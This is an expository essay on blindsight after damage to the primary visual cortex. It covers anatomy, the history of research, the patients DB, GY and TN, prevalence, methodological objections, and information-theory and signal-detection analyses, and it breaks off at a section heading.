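# Blindsight and whether the brain does more work than behaviour requires

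## The question and the background it needs

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. People who lose part of it report seeing nothing in a corresponding part of the visual field. But when an experimenter asks them to guess where a light appeared in that region, some of them look or point to the right place far more often than they would by chance. Psychologists and neurologists have studied the condition since the early 1970s, mostly for what it might reveal about consciousness.

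Blindsight also bears on how much of the brain a given behaviour needs. In their review of the field, Ajina and Bridge (2017) estimate that between a third and a half of the human brain handles visual input. If a person can locate a light without V1, and without reporting that they see it, what is the rest of the visual system for? One answer is that the brain does far more work than behaviour requires. Another is that locating a light is a poor measure of what vision is for. Choosing between them takes some anatomy, a few definitions and care with the words "more" and "requires", each of which can mean several things.

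### The main route and the ways around it

Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass their signals, after some processing, to ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. The two optic nerves meet behind the eyes, where fibres from the half of each retina nearer the nose cross over and the rest stay on their own side. Each hemisphere of the brain therefore receives the opposite half of the visual scene from both eyes, so a stroke that destroys the left V1 blinds a person, in both eyes, to everything on the right of the point they are looking at. This loss is called homonymous hemianopia.

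The largest share of the fibres ends in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The LGN sends most of its output to V1. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey* describes V1 as the major gateway into a network of more than 30 further visual areas. Anatomists call these areas extrastriate because an older name for V1 is the striate, or striped, cortex. V1 holds a complete and fine-grained map of the visual field, and its neurons respond to local features such as the tilt of an edge, its colour, the direction in which it moves, and the slight mismatch between the two eyes' images that gives depth. Neighbouring points in V1 serve neighbouring points in the scene, so a small wound there removes sight in a small patch of the visual field.

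Signals from the retina also reach the brain by routes that bypass V1. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, counts ten separate places to which the primate retina sends fibres. The fibres outside the LGN–V1 route are a minority of the optic nerve, but they still outnumber those of the auditory nerve five to one.

Research on blindsight focuses mainly on two routes around V1. The first runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. From there, signals pass to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, and on to visual areas outside V1. Ajina and Bridge cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of ganglion cells project to the colliculus. The second route passes through the LGN, like the main one, but skips V1 and goes directly to the cortical area specialised for visual motion, called hMT+ or V5 in people and MT in monkeys. Anatomists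 tracing this connection in monkeys estimate that it is roughly a tenth the size of the one from V1 to MT. Even so, when other experimenters cooled V1 to cut off its normal input to MT, some MT neurons responded as before, so signals must have been reaching them another way.

Researchers still disagree about which of these routes supports blindsight. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight* (2019) argues for the colliculus and pulvinar, whereas *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* (2024) assigns the main role to the LGN.

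Losing V1 also changes the rest of the visual system. Most LGN cells degenerate, followed by many of the retinal ganglion cells that fed them. Weiskrantz concludes that the parts of the eyes serving the blind region end up different in kind from those serving normal sight. Other connections may grow stronger, as Ajina and Bridge report for a man injured at age eight. A patient's performance may therefore understate or overstate what the side routes carried before the injury, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

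### What counts as blindsight

Eye clinics find the blind field with a test called perimetry. The patient stares at a central point while spots of light appear one at a time in different places, and presses a button on seeing one. The blind field is the region where spots appear but the patient doesn't press the button. The test relies on an everyday understanding of "seeing", as Werth (2022) makes explicit in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*.

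Blindsight is an above-chance response to stimuli in the blind field by someone who denies seeing them. It shows up in forced-choice tests rather than in perimetry, which is in effect a yes/no test of whether the person saw the stimulus. In a forced-choice test, the person must pick one of the given answers, such as left or right, even if they have to guess. With two answers, guessing alone would be right about 50% of the time. In 1996 Weiskrantz thought that only a minority of people with V1 damage had shown blindsight, and that nobody knew the true rate.

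Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, note that with identical stimuli the same subject may score about 50% on a yes/no test and over 90% when forced to choose. To see how this could happen, suppose a faint light appears on 50 of 100 trials. Brain activity fluctuates even without the light, so the person has some internal signal on every trial, and it is slightly stronger on average when the light appears. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well that signal separates light from no light, regardless of how ready the person is to say "yes". The response criterion is how strong the signal must be before the person says "yes".

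Someone with a very strict criterion says "no" a hundred times and scores 50%, the same as a person with no visual signal. If they must instead choose which of two intervals contained the light, the signal no longer has to meet a criterion. They only need to pick the interval with the stronger signal, and the same weak signal may let them score well above chance.

A high forced-choice score from someone who says they saw nothing does not by itself establish unconscious vision. The person may have a faint experience that they hesitate to call seeing. Critics raised this possibility within a decade of the first reports, and Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, still treat degraded conscious vision as one of the two main interpretations of blindsight. The dispute matters less for whether the brain does more work than behaviour requires than for theories of consciousness,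 because information about the light has reached some part of the brain that can influence an answer whether the experience is faint or absent.

The case for vision without V1 would be weaker if patients were responding to light that scattered into the sighted part of the field, or using an island of V1 that survived the injury. Weiskrantz thought the problem of stray light had been dealt with, and that surviving islands were unlikely as a general explanation. Two decades later, Ajina and Bridge still counted both among the field's challenges.

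Patients differ in what they say about their guesses. In type 1 blindsight, they report no awareness. In type 2, they report a feeling that something happened but deny that the feeling was visual. Weiskrantz developed "commentary keys" to record this on each trial. The patient presses one of two keys to answer the question, then one of two others to indicate whether there was any experience, however slight. Werth warns that researchers have also applied the label "type 2" to people who consciously see moving objects, but nothing else, in an otherwise blind field. That ability is called the Riddoch phenomenon, and it is clearer to keep it separate from type 2 blindsight.

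Some people may have the reverse of type 1 blindsight, correctly sensing that something is present but failing every forced-choice test. Derrien and colleagues call this "blindsense" and accept that the idea needs more confirmation.

### The early history

The first good evidence about V1 came from soldiers with head wounds. Tatsuji Inouye studied such wounds from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and the neurologist Gordon Holmes did the same in the First World War. According to *Sir Gordon Morgan Holmes (1876–1965)*, the small, fast rifle bullets of that war could pierce the skull without sending shock waves through the brain, and helmets did little to protect the back of the head. Holmes and the eye surgeon William Lister tested the visual fields of more than 400 wounded soldiers.

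*Gordon Holmes and the Irish spirit of adventure* (2025) describes how Holmes inferred a bullet's track from its entry and exit wounds, which he measured against landmarks on the skull, and related the track to the patch of vision the patient had lost. When a patient died of infection, Holmes also examined the brain. The location of the wound predicted which part of the visual field was blind.

In 1917 George Riddoch, an army doctor who examined men with similar wounds, noticed that some of them could see movement in the blind field but not stationary objects. The map could not account for this. Riddoch suggested that the brain treats motion as special. Holmes rejected the idea and insisted that "occipital lesions do not produce true dissociations of function" (the occipital lobe is the part of the brain that contains V1).

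Semir Zeki, in *Area V5* (2015), explains why Riddoch's observation was so easy to dismiss. Anatomists thought V1 was the only visual area, and Riddoch had placed the specialisation for motion inside it, so a bullet would have had to destroy V1 while sparing one of its functions. Nobody yet knew of the motion area outside V1 that would have explained the observation. On Holmes's view, the brain had one visual area containing one map, and nothing else could support sight if that area was lost.

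Research on monkeys challenged that view. In Cambridge in the 1960s, Lawrence Weiskrantz removed V1 from a rhesus monkey called Helen, who still seemed completely blind a year later. Nicholas Humphrey, then a doctoral student in the laboratory, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that he had doubts. Frogs see with the optic tectum, the midbrain structure that corresponds to the superior colliculus. Helen's was intact, so he wondered whether she could see with it too. He played with her and offered treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a week, she was reaching out to touch a small light when it flashed. After seven years of this, she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

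People with the same damage reported plain blindness partly because of how they were tested. A monkey can't describe what it sees, so experimenters reward it for correct choices, whereas doctors had been asking patients for descriptions. In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost asked patients to guess where a light was in their blind field. The patients moved their eyes towards it, though they insisted that they saw nothing there. The next year Weiskrantz and colleagues ran forced-choice tests on a man known as DB and named the ability blindsight. Weiskrantz later noted that the methods came from research on animals.

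### Four claims about surplus

"The brain does more than it needs" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The simplest explanation is that brains are redundant, meaning that several parts carry the same information or do the same job, so losing one does little harm. Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) uses a stricter definition, in which identical components have identical functions, and gives the many pacemaker cells behind a heartbeat as an example. Such redundancy is not necessarily wasteful, since repeating a message protects it against transmission errors and a spare part can replace a broken one. But V1 and the superior colliculus are clearly not duplicates. Their connections differ, and losing V1 removes nearly everything a person would call sight in the affected part of the visual field.

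Biologists call a system degenerate when structurally different parts of it can produce the same result, often while also doing different jobs. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with lifting a cup. Either hand can do it, so a person who injures one hand can still drink. Using both hands when one would do is redundant, in the paper's terms. Being able to drink with one hand doesn't show that the other was surplus before the injury.

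*Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) gives a neural example from the work of Eve Marder, who studies the small circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a movement of the crustacean stomach. Two models of the circuit with quite different ion channels and synapses produced the same firing pattern, and recordings showed that real animals also keep the same rhythm despite differences in structure. Blindsight looks far more like this case of different structures producing the same result than like duplication. The colliculus helps direct everyone's eyes, and after V1 damage its signals, or those on the direct line from the LGN to hMT+, may be enough to guide a guess.

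Another possible claim, about information rather than parts of the brain, is that brains carry signals that behaviour never uses. The imaginary patient who says "no" a hundred times, while holding enough signal to pass a forced-choice test, is a small example, since the yes/no answers don't use that signal. But the patient uses the same signal when pressed to guess, which suggests how hard it is to call a signal "unused". An experimenter can show fairly easily that a neuron's activity distinguishes two pictures, but it is much harder to show that nothing else in the brain ever uses the distinction.

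The most radical claim is that some processing has no effect on behaviour, so an animal without it would do exactly the same things in every circumstance. Blindsight does not support this claim. Patients can guess correctly without conscious sight, but this does not show that conscious sight has no effect on behaviour. People who lose conscious sight in half their visual field do behave differently, and their remaining visual abilities tend to show only when somebody prompts them to guess. The processing that patients do not report also affects what they do, which is how experimenters discovered it.

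### Required for what, and by what?

Whether the brain does more work than behaviour requires depends on the behaviour in question. Sajid and colleagues point out that what is redundant in one setting may not be in another, and locating a spot of light on a plain background is among the simplest things a visual system has to do. Ajina and Bridge describe an experiment by Whitwell and colleagues on a patient who opened the hand to the right width for an object in the blind field, but could no longer do so when there was a delay between the object being presented and the grasp. V1 therefore looks dispensable for sizing the hand in an immediate grasp but necessary in a delayed one. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey* reports that Helen, who moved skilfully among obstacles, could not recognise faces or food, which would be a serious loss for a monkey that had to feed itself and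 live among other monkeys.

Laboratory sessions also can't test everything an animal has to do over its life. An animal has to learn from what it sees, and it may need some abilities only a handful of times, when a predator comes from an odd direction or the light is very bad. Brain machinery for those moments would seem unused in almost any experiment, so short tests make it easy to overstate how much of the brain's work is surplus. But the opposite view, that every part must be good for something, is almost impossible to refute, because one can always imagine an emergency that nobody has tested. Anyone arguing for either view therefore has to specify which behaviour they mean.

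What a behaviour requires also depends on whether the question is about a particular brain or about any mechanism that could produce the behaviour. A particular brain needs at least the parts that an experimenter would have to leave in place, given its existing wiring, for the behaviour to survive. A mechanism built from scratch could need far less, since two light sensors and a motor can turn towards a lamp. By that second standard, nearly all of a human's or a frog's brain is surplus to the task, but it does not follow that either animal could do without any of it. A brain that gained a cortical route in addition to an older midbrain one may well depend on parts that an engineer starting afresh would leave out.

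Lesion studies provide evidence about what an existing brain needs to produce a behaviour, usually after it has had weeks or years to adjust to its injury. Estimates based on information rates or artificial systems concern what mechanisms in general need. A large gap between the two estimates would be interesting evidence about how brains evolved, but it would not show that any part of the brain is unused.

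## Case studies of people with V1 damage

Much of what psychologists know about blindsight comes from a handful of patients whom they have tested for years. The first result came in 1973, when Pöppel, Held and Frost asked patients to move their eyes towards lights they could not see. They found only a "slight tendency" to look in the correct direction, as the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder writes in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*.

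Weiskrantz and colleagues ran the same test on DB, and his eye movements also matched the position of the light only weakly. When they then asked him to reach for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. DB had the same injury in both tests, so a weak score can come from how a patient has to respond as well as from weak vision.

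### DB: lines, letters and faint stripes

DB, born in 1940, had a tangle of abnormal blood vessels at the back of his right hemisphere. In 1973 a surgeon removed it, along with tissue extending about 6 cm forward from the tip of the occipital lobe. Weiskrantz thought, based on the surgical notes, that the operation had removed most of V1 on that side. Afterwards, DB could not see anything to his left. Some sight returned in the upper left in 1976, so experimenters later concentrated on the lower left, which had stayed blind.

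Besides pointing at lights, DB could tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. Someone who could sense only the tilt of lines might be able to tell an X from an O without recognising either shape, because an X consists of two slanted strokes and an O has no straight ones.

*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007) reports tests of DB three decades after his operation. A small patch of faint stripes, about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, appeared in one of two time intervals, and DB pressed a button to say which. The stripes had a contrast of only 7%, and the patch's average brightness matched the grey background. DB chose the right interval on 87% of 30 trials when the patch was on his blind side, but scored only 50% when it was on his sighted side, equally far from the point he was looking at.

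DB may have approached the two sides differently, since he found the sighted trials tiring but felt he was only guessing on the blind side. The experimenters therefore mixed the two sides at random, with 50 trials each, and he still scored 84% on the blind side and 56% on the sighted side. They also varied the contrast, with 50 to 70 trials at each level. His blind side reached 77% at a contrast of 6% and 92% at 8%, while his sighted side reached 60% at 8% and was not reliably above chance until 12%. Six people of about his age with normal vision averaged 57% on the original patch, so his sighted side wasn't unusually poor.

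DB, who was missing most of V1 on the relevant side, outperformed people with intact brains at detecting this one pattern in this one position. Some of the gap could be due to practice, since he had been taking part in vision experiments since the 1970s and the six controls came from a panel of the general public. Detecting faint stripes is also very different from reading or recognising a friend.

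### GY: movement and sudden change

GY was injured at the age of eight in a road accident that destroyed his left V1, except for the part serving the centre of gaze. His best-known ability is responding to movement. When Weiskrantz asked him to copy the path of a moving target with his hand, GY could follow straight and curved paths anywhere in the blind half of his visual field. An eye tracker confirmed that his eyes stayed still.

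In another task, a small spot moved across 20 degrees of the blind field, and GY had to say in which of two directions it had gone. When the experimenters made the spot slower or fainter, he stopped reporting any experience of it but still answered accurately. This is good evidence that some signal from the blind field guides his answers, but not yet that he perceives motion, because he could have worked out the direction just from where the spot started and stopped.

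GY's scores depended heavily on small details of the stimulus. He performed at chance when a patch of light faded in and out at a rate that works well for normal vision, but was almost perfect when the experimenters made the change slightly more abrupt. Testing only the first version would have suggested that he could not detect patches of light. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) also reports that his ability to discriminate stimuli varied markedly at any given level of awareness.

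To compare GY's sighted and blind sides fairly, one group of experimenters showed him bars and adjusted them until both sides were equally difficult. Discover reported that they had to make the bars much fainter on the sighted side, and that GY then got about 75% right on each side. GY was far less sensitive on his blind side, unlike DB when he was tested with stripes.

### TN: blind on both sides

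DB and GY could each see normally in half of the visual field, but TN could not. Two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed his visual cortex on both sides when he was 52. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that extensive tests found no sign of visual awareness or of a working V1, and that he used a stick and needed a guide to get around.

De Gelder and colleagues noticed that TN sometimes seemed to avoid things in his way, so they tested him in a long corridor that they had filled with boxes, chairs and other office clutter. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, they told him that the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane, and a researcher walked behind him in case he stumbled. TN went round every obstacle. Afterwards he insisted that he had simply walked down the corridor, and he could not describe his detours.

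The film of this walk is probably the most famous evidence for blindsight, because avoiding obstacles on foot is much closer to ordinary life than pressing one of two buttons. But the walk is much harder to score. A forced-choice test has a known chance level, whereas nobody can say how many collisions to expect from a blind man on that route without testing other blind people on it. Some blind people can also detect obstacles from echoes, and the film cannot rule out that TN did so. The walk makes it very plausible that TN's remaining vision could guide his movements, but it does not measure how much vision he had.

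### Faces and colours

GY's sensitivity to faces was a surprise, because faces are more complicated than spots and stripes. In tests that began in 1999, de Gelder and colleagues played films of faces in his blind field. He could reliably guess the expression but seemed unable to tell whose face it was. Ten years later, they put electrodes over the facial muscles of GY and DB and showed them happy and fearful faces, and bodies whose faces were blurred. Both men's muscles responded to the emotion on the blind side as well as the sighted side, and responded sooner to the unseen pictures. Young (2025), in *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision*, reports that TN similarly smiled in the clinic when an examiner smiled at him.

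*On the bright side of blindsight* (de Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, 2024; *Cerebral Cortex*, January 2025 issue), the most recent case report on TN, is about colour. It describes how he responded to ordinary objects such as tulips, books and Lego bricks. In one trial, an experimenter put a red block and a green block on the table and asked him to reach for the red one. TN objected that he couldn't see any blocks. When asked to try again, he looked down, said the red block was there, and picked it up in a single movement.

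He was slower with some objects, spending up to a minute turning them over and holding them at different distances before saying that the colour had suddenly "pierced" his eye. He repeatedly identified red objects, had difficulty with blue ones and could not pick out green ones. Unlike most people with blindsight, he said he was aware of the colour. Humphrey, in *Phenomenal consciousness*, raises the possibility that people with damage on only one side report less because they still have normal vision on the other.

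Informal observations of TN should not yet be treated as a measurement of colour vision. Someone reaching for one of two blocks will pick the red one half the time by luck, and everyday objects that differ in colour usually differ in brightness as well. A proper test would vary the brightness at random over many trials, so that only colour reliably indicated the right choice. The team argues for observing TN informally because standard tests may miss abilities like his. That may be right, but they would still need a formal test to establish what ability they had found.

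Earlier experiments on other patients came closer to that standard. Weiskrantz describes work by Stoerig and Cowey, who measured three patients' sensitivity to different wavelengths of light in the blind field. The pattern of peaks and troughs was normal, though sensitivity was up to ten times lower. The patients reported no experience of the lights, but by guessing they could tell apart wavelengths that were fairly close together, which is not quite the same as seeing colours.

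### Where the abilities run out

A red apple looks red in both sunshine and lamplight, even though the light reaching the eye is quite different. Vision scientists call this colour constancy. It requires the brain to separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light falling on it. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz found in 2007 that DB could not do this in his blind field, where he matched coloured stimuli purely by the wavelengths reaching his eye.

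The philosopher Ian Phillips puts this finding alongside two others in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. Azzopardi and Hock found in 2011 that GY could detect shifting patterns of light and dark (motion energy), but not an object changing its position or shape. Alexander and Cowey concluded in 2010 that GY and another patient, MS, detected and located things using only sharp edges in brightness and sudden changes. Phillips argues that such abilities fall short of perception because the patients register the light at the eye and not the things it comes from.

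The evidence is useful even if one rejects that definition of perception. It suggests that tests of detection, location and motion may all draw on the same crude signal. If each new position of a moving target sets off another flicker, GY may not be tracking an object when he follows the target with his hand. But the reactions to facial expressions are hard to explain in this way, unless fearful and happy faces differ in the edges they contain.

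Patients are also sensitive to only a narrow range of detail. Scientists measure this with striped patterns, counting the pairs of light and dark stripes in one degree of the visual field, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Trevethan and colleagues cite a study of ten patients in which eight responded best to fewer than four pairs per degree. The typical peak was about one pair per degree, and DB's was three. Normal vision can resolve 30 or more. De Gelder compares the best patterns for blindsight to venetian blinds seen from 1.5 to 4.5 metres away.

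Prompting matters too. TN did not reach for the red block until the experimenter insisted, and de Gelder expects him to depend on his white cane until he is convinced that he can see without knowing it. Some effects occur without guessing. In one experiment, a patient pressed a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side, and did so faster if a grey square appeared on the blind side at the same time. Weiskrantz mentions an experiment with the opposite result, in which a light in the blind field slowed the response to a later light on the sighted side. In both cases nobody asked about the unseen stimulus, but the patient was already doing a visual task. There is much less evidence that patients use blindsight to start an action unprompted.

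### How many patients have it

The best-known cases became famous partly because they did well, so testing a whole group in the same way gives a better idea of what usually happens after V1 damage. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (Willis, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 people whom researchers at Oxford had recruited over about ten years. It lists 20 of them (51%) as having blindsight.

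Of the first 17 people, who came from an earlier study that Ajina and Bridge also describe, 12 (71%) had blindsight, compared with only 8 (36%) of the 22 who joined later. Such a large difference within one research programme is a good reason not to rely much on "about half" as an estimate for patients in general. Another reason is that the volunteers had no other neurological problems, unlike many people who have had a stroke.

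The result also depends on the pass mark. Each patient had to say which of two intervals contained a drifting striped patch, and Willis and colleagues used the 20 trials with the strongest contrast to decide who was above chance. Someone guessing will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time, so with the usual 5% cut-off a patient needs 15 out of 20. A patient whose true accuracy is 70% would fail more often than not, so a test this short misses many people with weak residual vision. But Willis and colleagues counted correct responses whether or not the patient was aware of the patch, so fewer than 20 people may meet the strict definition of blindsight.

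Other groups have reported very different figures. In *Visual Field Reconstruction in Hemianopia Using fMRI Based Mapping Techniques*, 10 of 13 patients passed a motion-detection test, though some of them may also be among the 39. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, none of 12 did. These patients scored between 46% and 55% at detecting a stimulus, and were also at chance on facial expression, gender and simple shapes.

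The same patient can pass one test and fail another. *Lights from the Dark* reports on two women tested with striped patterns. LF was at chance throughout, while SL scored 66% when the stripes moved and 55%, no better than chance, when they were still. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* adds that SL could not tell red from green in her blind field, even when the colours were easy to distinguish.

Weiskrantz thought that blindsight varies between patients mainly because their injuries differ. Strokes and wounds rarely damage only V1, and they may destroy the areas reached by the routes that bypass it. The age at injury probably matters too. Some of the variation also comes from the experimenters, who choose different stimuli and ask people to spend long, tiring sessions guessing about things they can't see. Many patients who seem to lack blindsight may never have been tested with the right stimulus.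 The only way to find out would be to give a large group the kind of extensive, varied testing that GY received.

### Stray light, eye movements and spared cortex

Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) argued in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* that stray light or surviving pieces of V1 could explain every blindsight result reported by then. They tested the effect of stray light themselves.

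Each eye has a natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light-sensitive cells. Campion and colleagues placed targets inside the blind spots of people with normal vision, who could therefore use only the light that scattered from there onto the rest of the retina. They performed much as blindsight patients do, and so did people with half-field blindness when scattered light was their only cue.

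Weiskrantz describes an experiment that provides the best reply to the stray-light objection. Researchers shone a light onto a patient's blind spot, and the patient could not detect it, so too little light was scattering out to be of use. When they moved the same light to the blind field around that spot, the patient detected it reliably. Stray light could hardly explain this detection.

DB's results with faint stripes are also good evidence against the scattered-light explanation. The striped patch had exactly the same average brightness as its background, so scattering would blur the stripes into the surrounding grey. DB also failed to detect the patch when it appeared directly in his sighted field, so it is hard to see how a weaker, blurrier version scattered there from his blind field could have raised his score to 87%.

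Eye movements are easier to control for. If a patient looks towards the blind side, even briefly, the target may land in the sighted field. Experimenters have therefore monitored the eyes of GY, DB and others during testing, and Weiskrantz thought this ruled out eye movements as an explanation. TN was blind across his whole visual field, so neither eye movements nor stray light could bring the target into a sighted area.

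The objection about surviving cortex has held up better. In 1992 Fendrich and colleagues tested a man who was blind on one side after a stroke. They used a device that kept the image at a fixed point on his retina even when his eyes moved. They found blindsight in a region one degree across, but he detected nothing elsewhere in the area they tested. A scan showed a small remnant of V1, and Fendrich's colleague Michael Gazzaniga later suggested that blindsight needs some surviving V1.

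That explanation doesn't fit GY. He could follow targets across the whole of his blind half-field, which would require islands almost everywhere. When researchers tested him with the same kind of device, they found no islands, and scans showed no surviving V1 except the part serving the centre of gaze. It fits monkeys even less well, because experimenters can remove all of V1 and confirm the removal afterwards. It could still be true of some patients. DB's lesion, known mainly from a surgeon's notes, is described as covering "most of V1", so some of it may have survived.

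Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Conscious vision in blindness*, studied FS, who has had a wedge-shaped blind area on his right since an accident in 1979. When a stationary vertical bar stretches across this area, he sees two separate pieces. When the bar moves sideways, he sees all of it, including more than 20 degrees that should be invisible. One obvious explanation is that his brain was still receiving motion signals from the blind area.

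But FS also saw a complete bar when the experimenters covered its middle, so that nothing was moving in the blind area. The effect disappeared when the upper and lower parts had different colours. His brain was evidently filling the gap with what it received from above and below, and Bao and colleagues think surviving parts of V1 were probably responsible. A patient's report of seeing something in the blind field is therefore not enough to show that light from that part of the scene had any influence.

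The boundaries of the blind field can also be less certain than the clinical map suggests. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), two of eight patients with cerebral blindness reported seeing more than 90% of the targets in the supposedly blind area. Including such people in a study of blindsight would make unconscious vision look much better than it is.

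### How little information a good score needs

If a score of 75% or 90% is genuine, one way to estimate how much vision it takes is to calculate how much information the patient's choices carry about the stimulus. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

Before each trial of DB's test, someone who cannot see the screen has one bit of uncertainty about which interval contains the stripes. DB's answer removes some of it, but not all, because he is sometimes wrong and nobody knows on which trials. If he is right with probability p, and equally often wrong about each interval, the information in each answer is

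1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Pure guessing gives zero and a perfect score gives one bit. The relation in between is far from proportional. At 75% correct, the sum is 1 − 0.31 − 0.50, or about 0.19 bits, so a patient who is halfway from chance to perfection conveys less than a fifth of the available information. At 90% it is still only 0.53. Applied to the scores above, and assuming that errors were equally common in both directions, the formula gives these figures:

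| Patient and task | Correct | Bits per trial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB, stripes at 8% contrast | 92% | 0.60 | Trevethan and colleagues |
| DB, stripes at 7%, one side at a time | 87% | 0.44 | Trevethan and colleagues |
| DB, stripes at 7%, sides mixed | 84% | 0.37 | Trevethan and colleagues |
| GY, bars matched for difficulty | about 75% | 0.19 | Discover |
| SL, moving stripes | 66% | 0.07 | *Lights from the Dark* |

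These estimates are rough. DB's 87%, for instance, comes from 30 trials, so his long-run accuracy could plausibly have been from 69% to 96%, which corresponds to 0.11 to 0.77 bits.

A person who correctly names one of a thousand equally likely objects conveys about 10 bits of information, more than fifty times as much as GY did with each judgement of the bars. A simple light sensor connected to a switch could get a perfect score on many detection tests. These tests require so little that a patient can do very well on them after losing almost everything that makes sight useful. A score of 90% without V1 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of vision survives, or that V1 contributes only the remaining 10%.

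The same arithmetic also limits what sceptics can conclude. A patient choosing between two answers can convey at most one bit, however much they see, so a low figure may reflect the limits of the test rather than of the patient's vision. Following a curved path by hand, as GY did, and walking round the furniture in a corridor must both take more than one bit. Two patients who both score 90% on a button-press test might have very different amounts of vision left, and an experimenter would have to offer many more than two possible answers to find out.

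## Tests of whether blindsight is really unconscious

People with blindsight get some information from the blind field, often less than one bit per judgement, and researchers disagree about whether they experience any of it. Weiskrantz and most psychologists after him concluded that patients can make deliberate visual choices without awareness. Critics since Campion and colleagues have suspected that patients do experience the stimulus, but so faintly and strangely that they decline to call it seeing. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) defends the critics' view in detail. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (Michel and Lau) is a reply to Phillips.

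Both views fit a patient who guesses correctly and denies having seen anything. To find out which is right, experimenters have changed how they ask about experience and checked whether patients still beat chance on trials where they report no experience.

### How a cautious answer can hide a signal

Suppose an observer's internal signal varies from trial to trial, following a bell curve. On blank trials it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint light raises the average to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1.

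In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the observer picks whichever of two intervals has the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1. Its standard deviation is √2, because both intervals contribute noise. The observer is right whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

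Now suppose the experimenter shows the same observer one interval at a time and asks whether they saw a light. An unbiased observer would say "yes" to any signal above 0.5, the midpoint between the two averages. A cautious observer might set the criterion at 2 instead, and would then say "yes" on 1 − Φ(1), or about 16%, of the trials with a light and on 1 − Φ(2), or about 2%, of the blanks.

This observer denies seeing 84% of the lights but picks the correct interval 76% of the time. If half the trials are blank, 57% of the yes/no answers are correct. In this example the observer uses a single signal in both tests, although an experimenter who compared 57% with 76% might infer that an unconscious signal was helping with the guesses.

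Raw percentages from the two tests would not be comparable even without the caution. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 gets 69% on the yes/no test, because they have one sample to judge instead of two to compare. The remedy is to convert both scores to d′. For the yes/no test the formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of lights the observer reports, F is the proportion of blanks they wrongly report as lights, and z is the inverse of Φ. In the example, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.02) about −2, so d′ comes out at 1 again.

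A person's criterion for saying they saw something can also shift for reasons unrelated to vision. Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, imagines asking someone whether they see a light, paying them $1 for each correct "yes" and charging them $100 for each false one. The person would deny seeing all but the most obvious lights, but few people would think the money had changed what that person experienced.

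### GY with still and moving targets

Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), measured how cautious GY was. When he had to say whether a white disc had appeared, his criterion was 1.867 units above the midpoint, but in forced choice he had essentially no bias. An observer with a d′ of 1 and a criterion that strict would report only about 9% of the discs. Much of the contrast between GY's denials and his good guesses could therefore come from caution.

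They also compared his sensitivity in the two tests, after correcting for the advantage of having two intervals. His sensitivity did not differ significantly for moving bars or moving clusters of dots, but for stationary stripes it was higher in forced choice at all four contrasts they tried. They had first reported this gap for stationary targets in 1997, using graded answers to estimate his sensitivity across a range of criteria, and did not find it in people with normal vision.

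A strict criterion can't explain the gap, because d′ already allows for how strict the criterion is. Many researchers took the result to mean that forced choice draws on a signal that awareness doesn't. But the calculation assumes that the criterion stays constant, and Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's might vary, which would have the same effect as extra noise. If the criterion varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, an observer whose true d′ was 1 would appear to have a yes/no d′ of only 0.71. The forced-choice score would stay the same, because the observer only compares two intervals. On some tests, GY's answers did depend on his previous answers, as they would if his criterion were unstable.

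Phillips and Michel and Lau differ on why GY's criterion would wander for stationary targets but not for moving ones. Phillips thinks that GY makes no use of stationary things in his blind field in everyday life, so he has no past experience to steady his judgement. Michel and Lau think his criterion wanders because he has no conscious experience of the stripes to anchor it, whereas he is sometimes aware of movement. They add that Phillips's explanation requires GY to use blind-field motion in daily life, and that there is no evidence he does. Both explanations are guesses about a single patient, and the sensitivity scores cannot show which is right. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys, so the gap is unlikely to come from GY's beliefs about his own condition.

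### Changing the question

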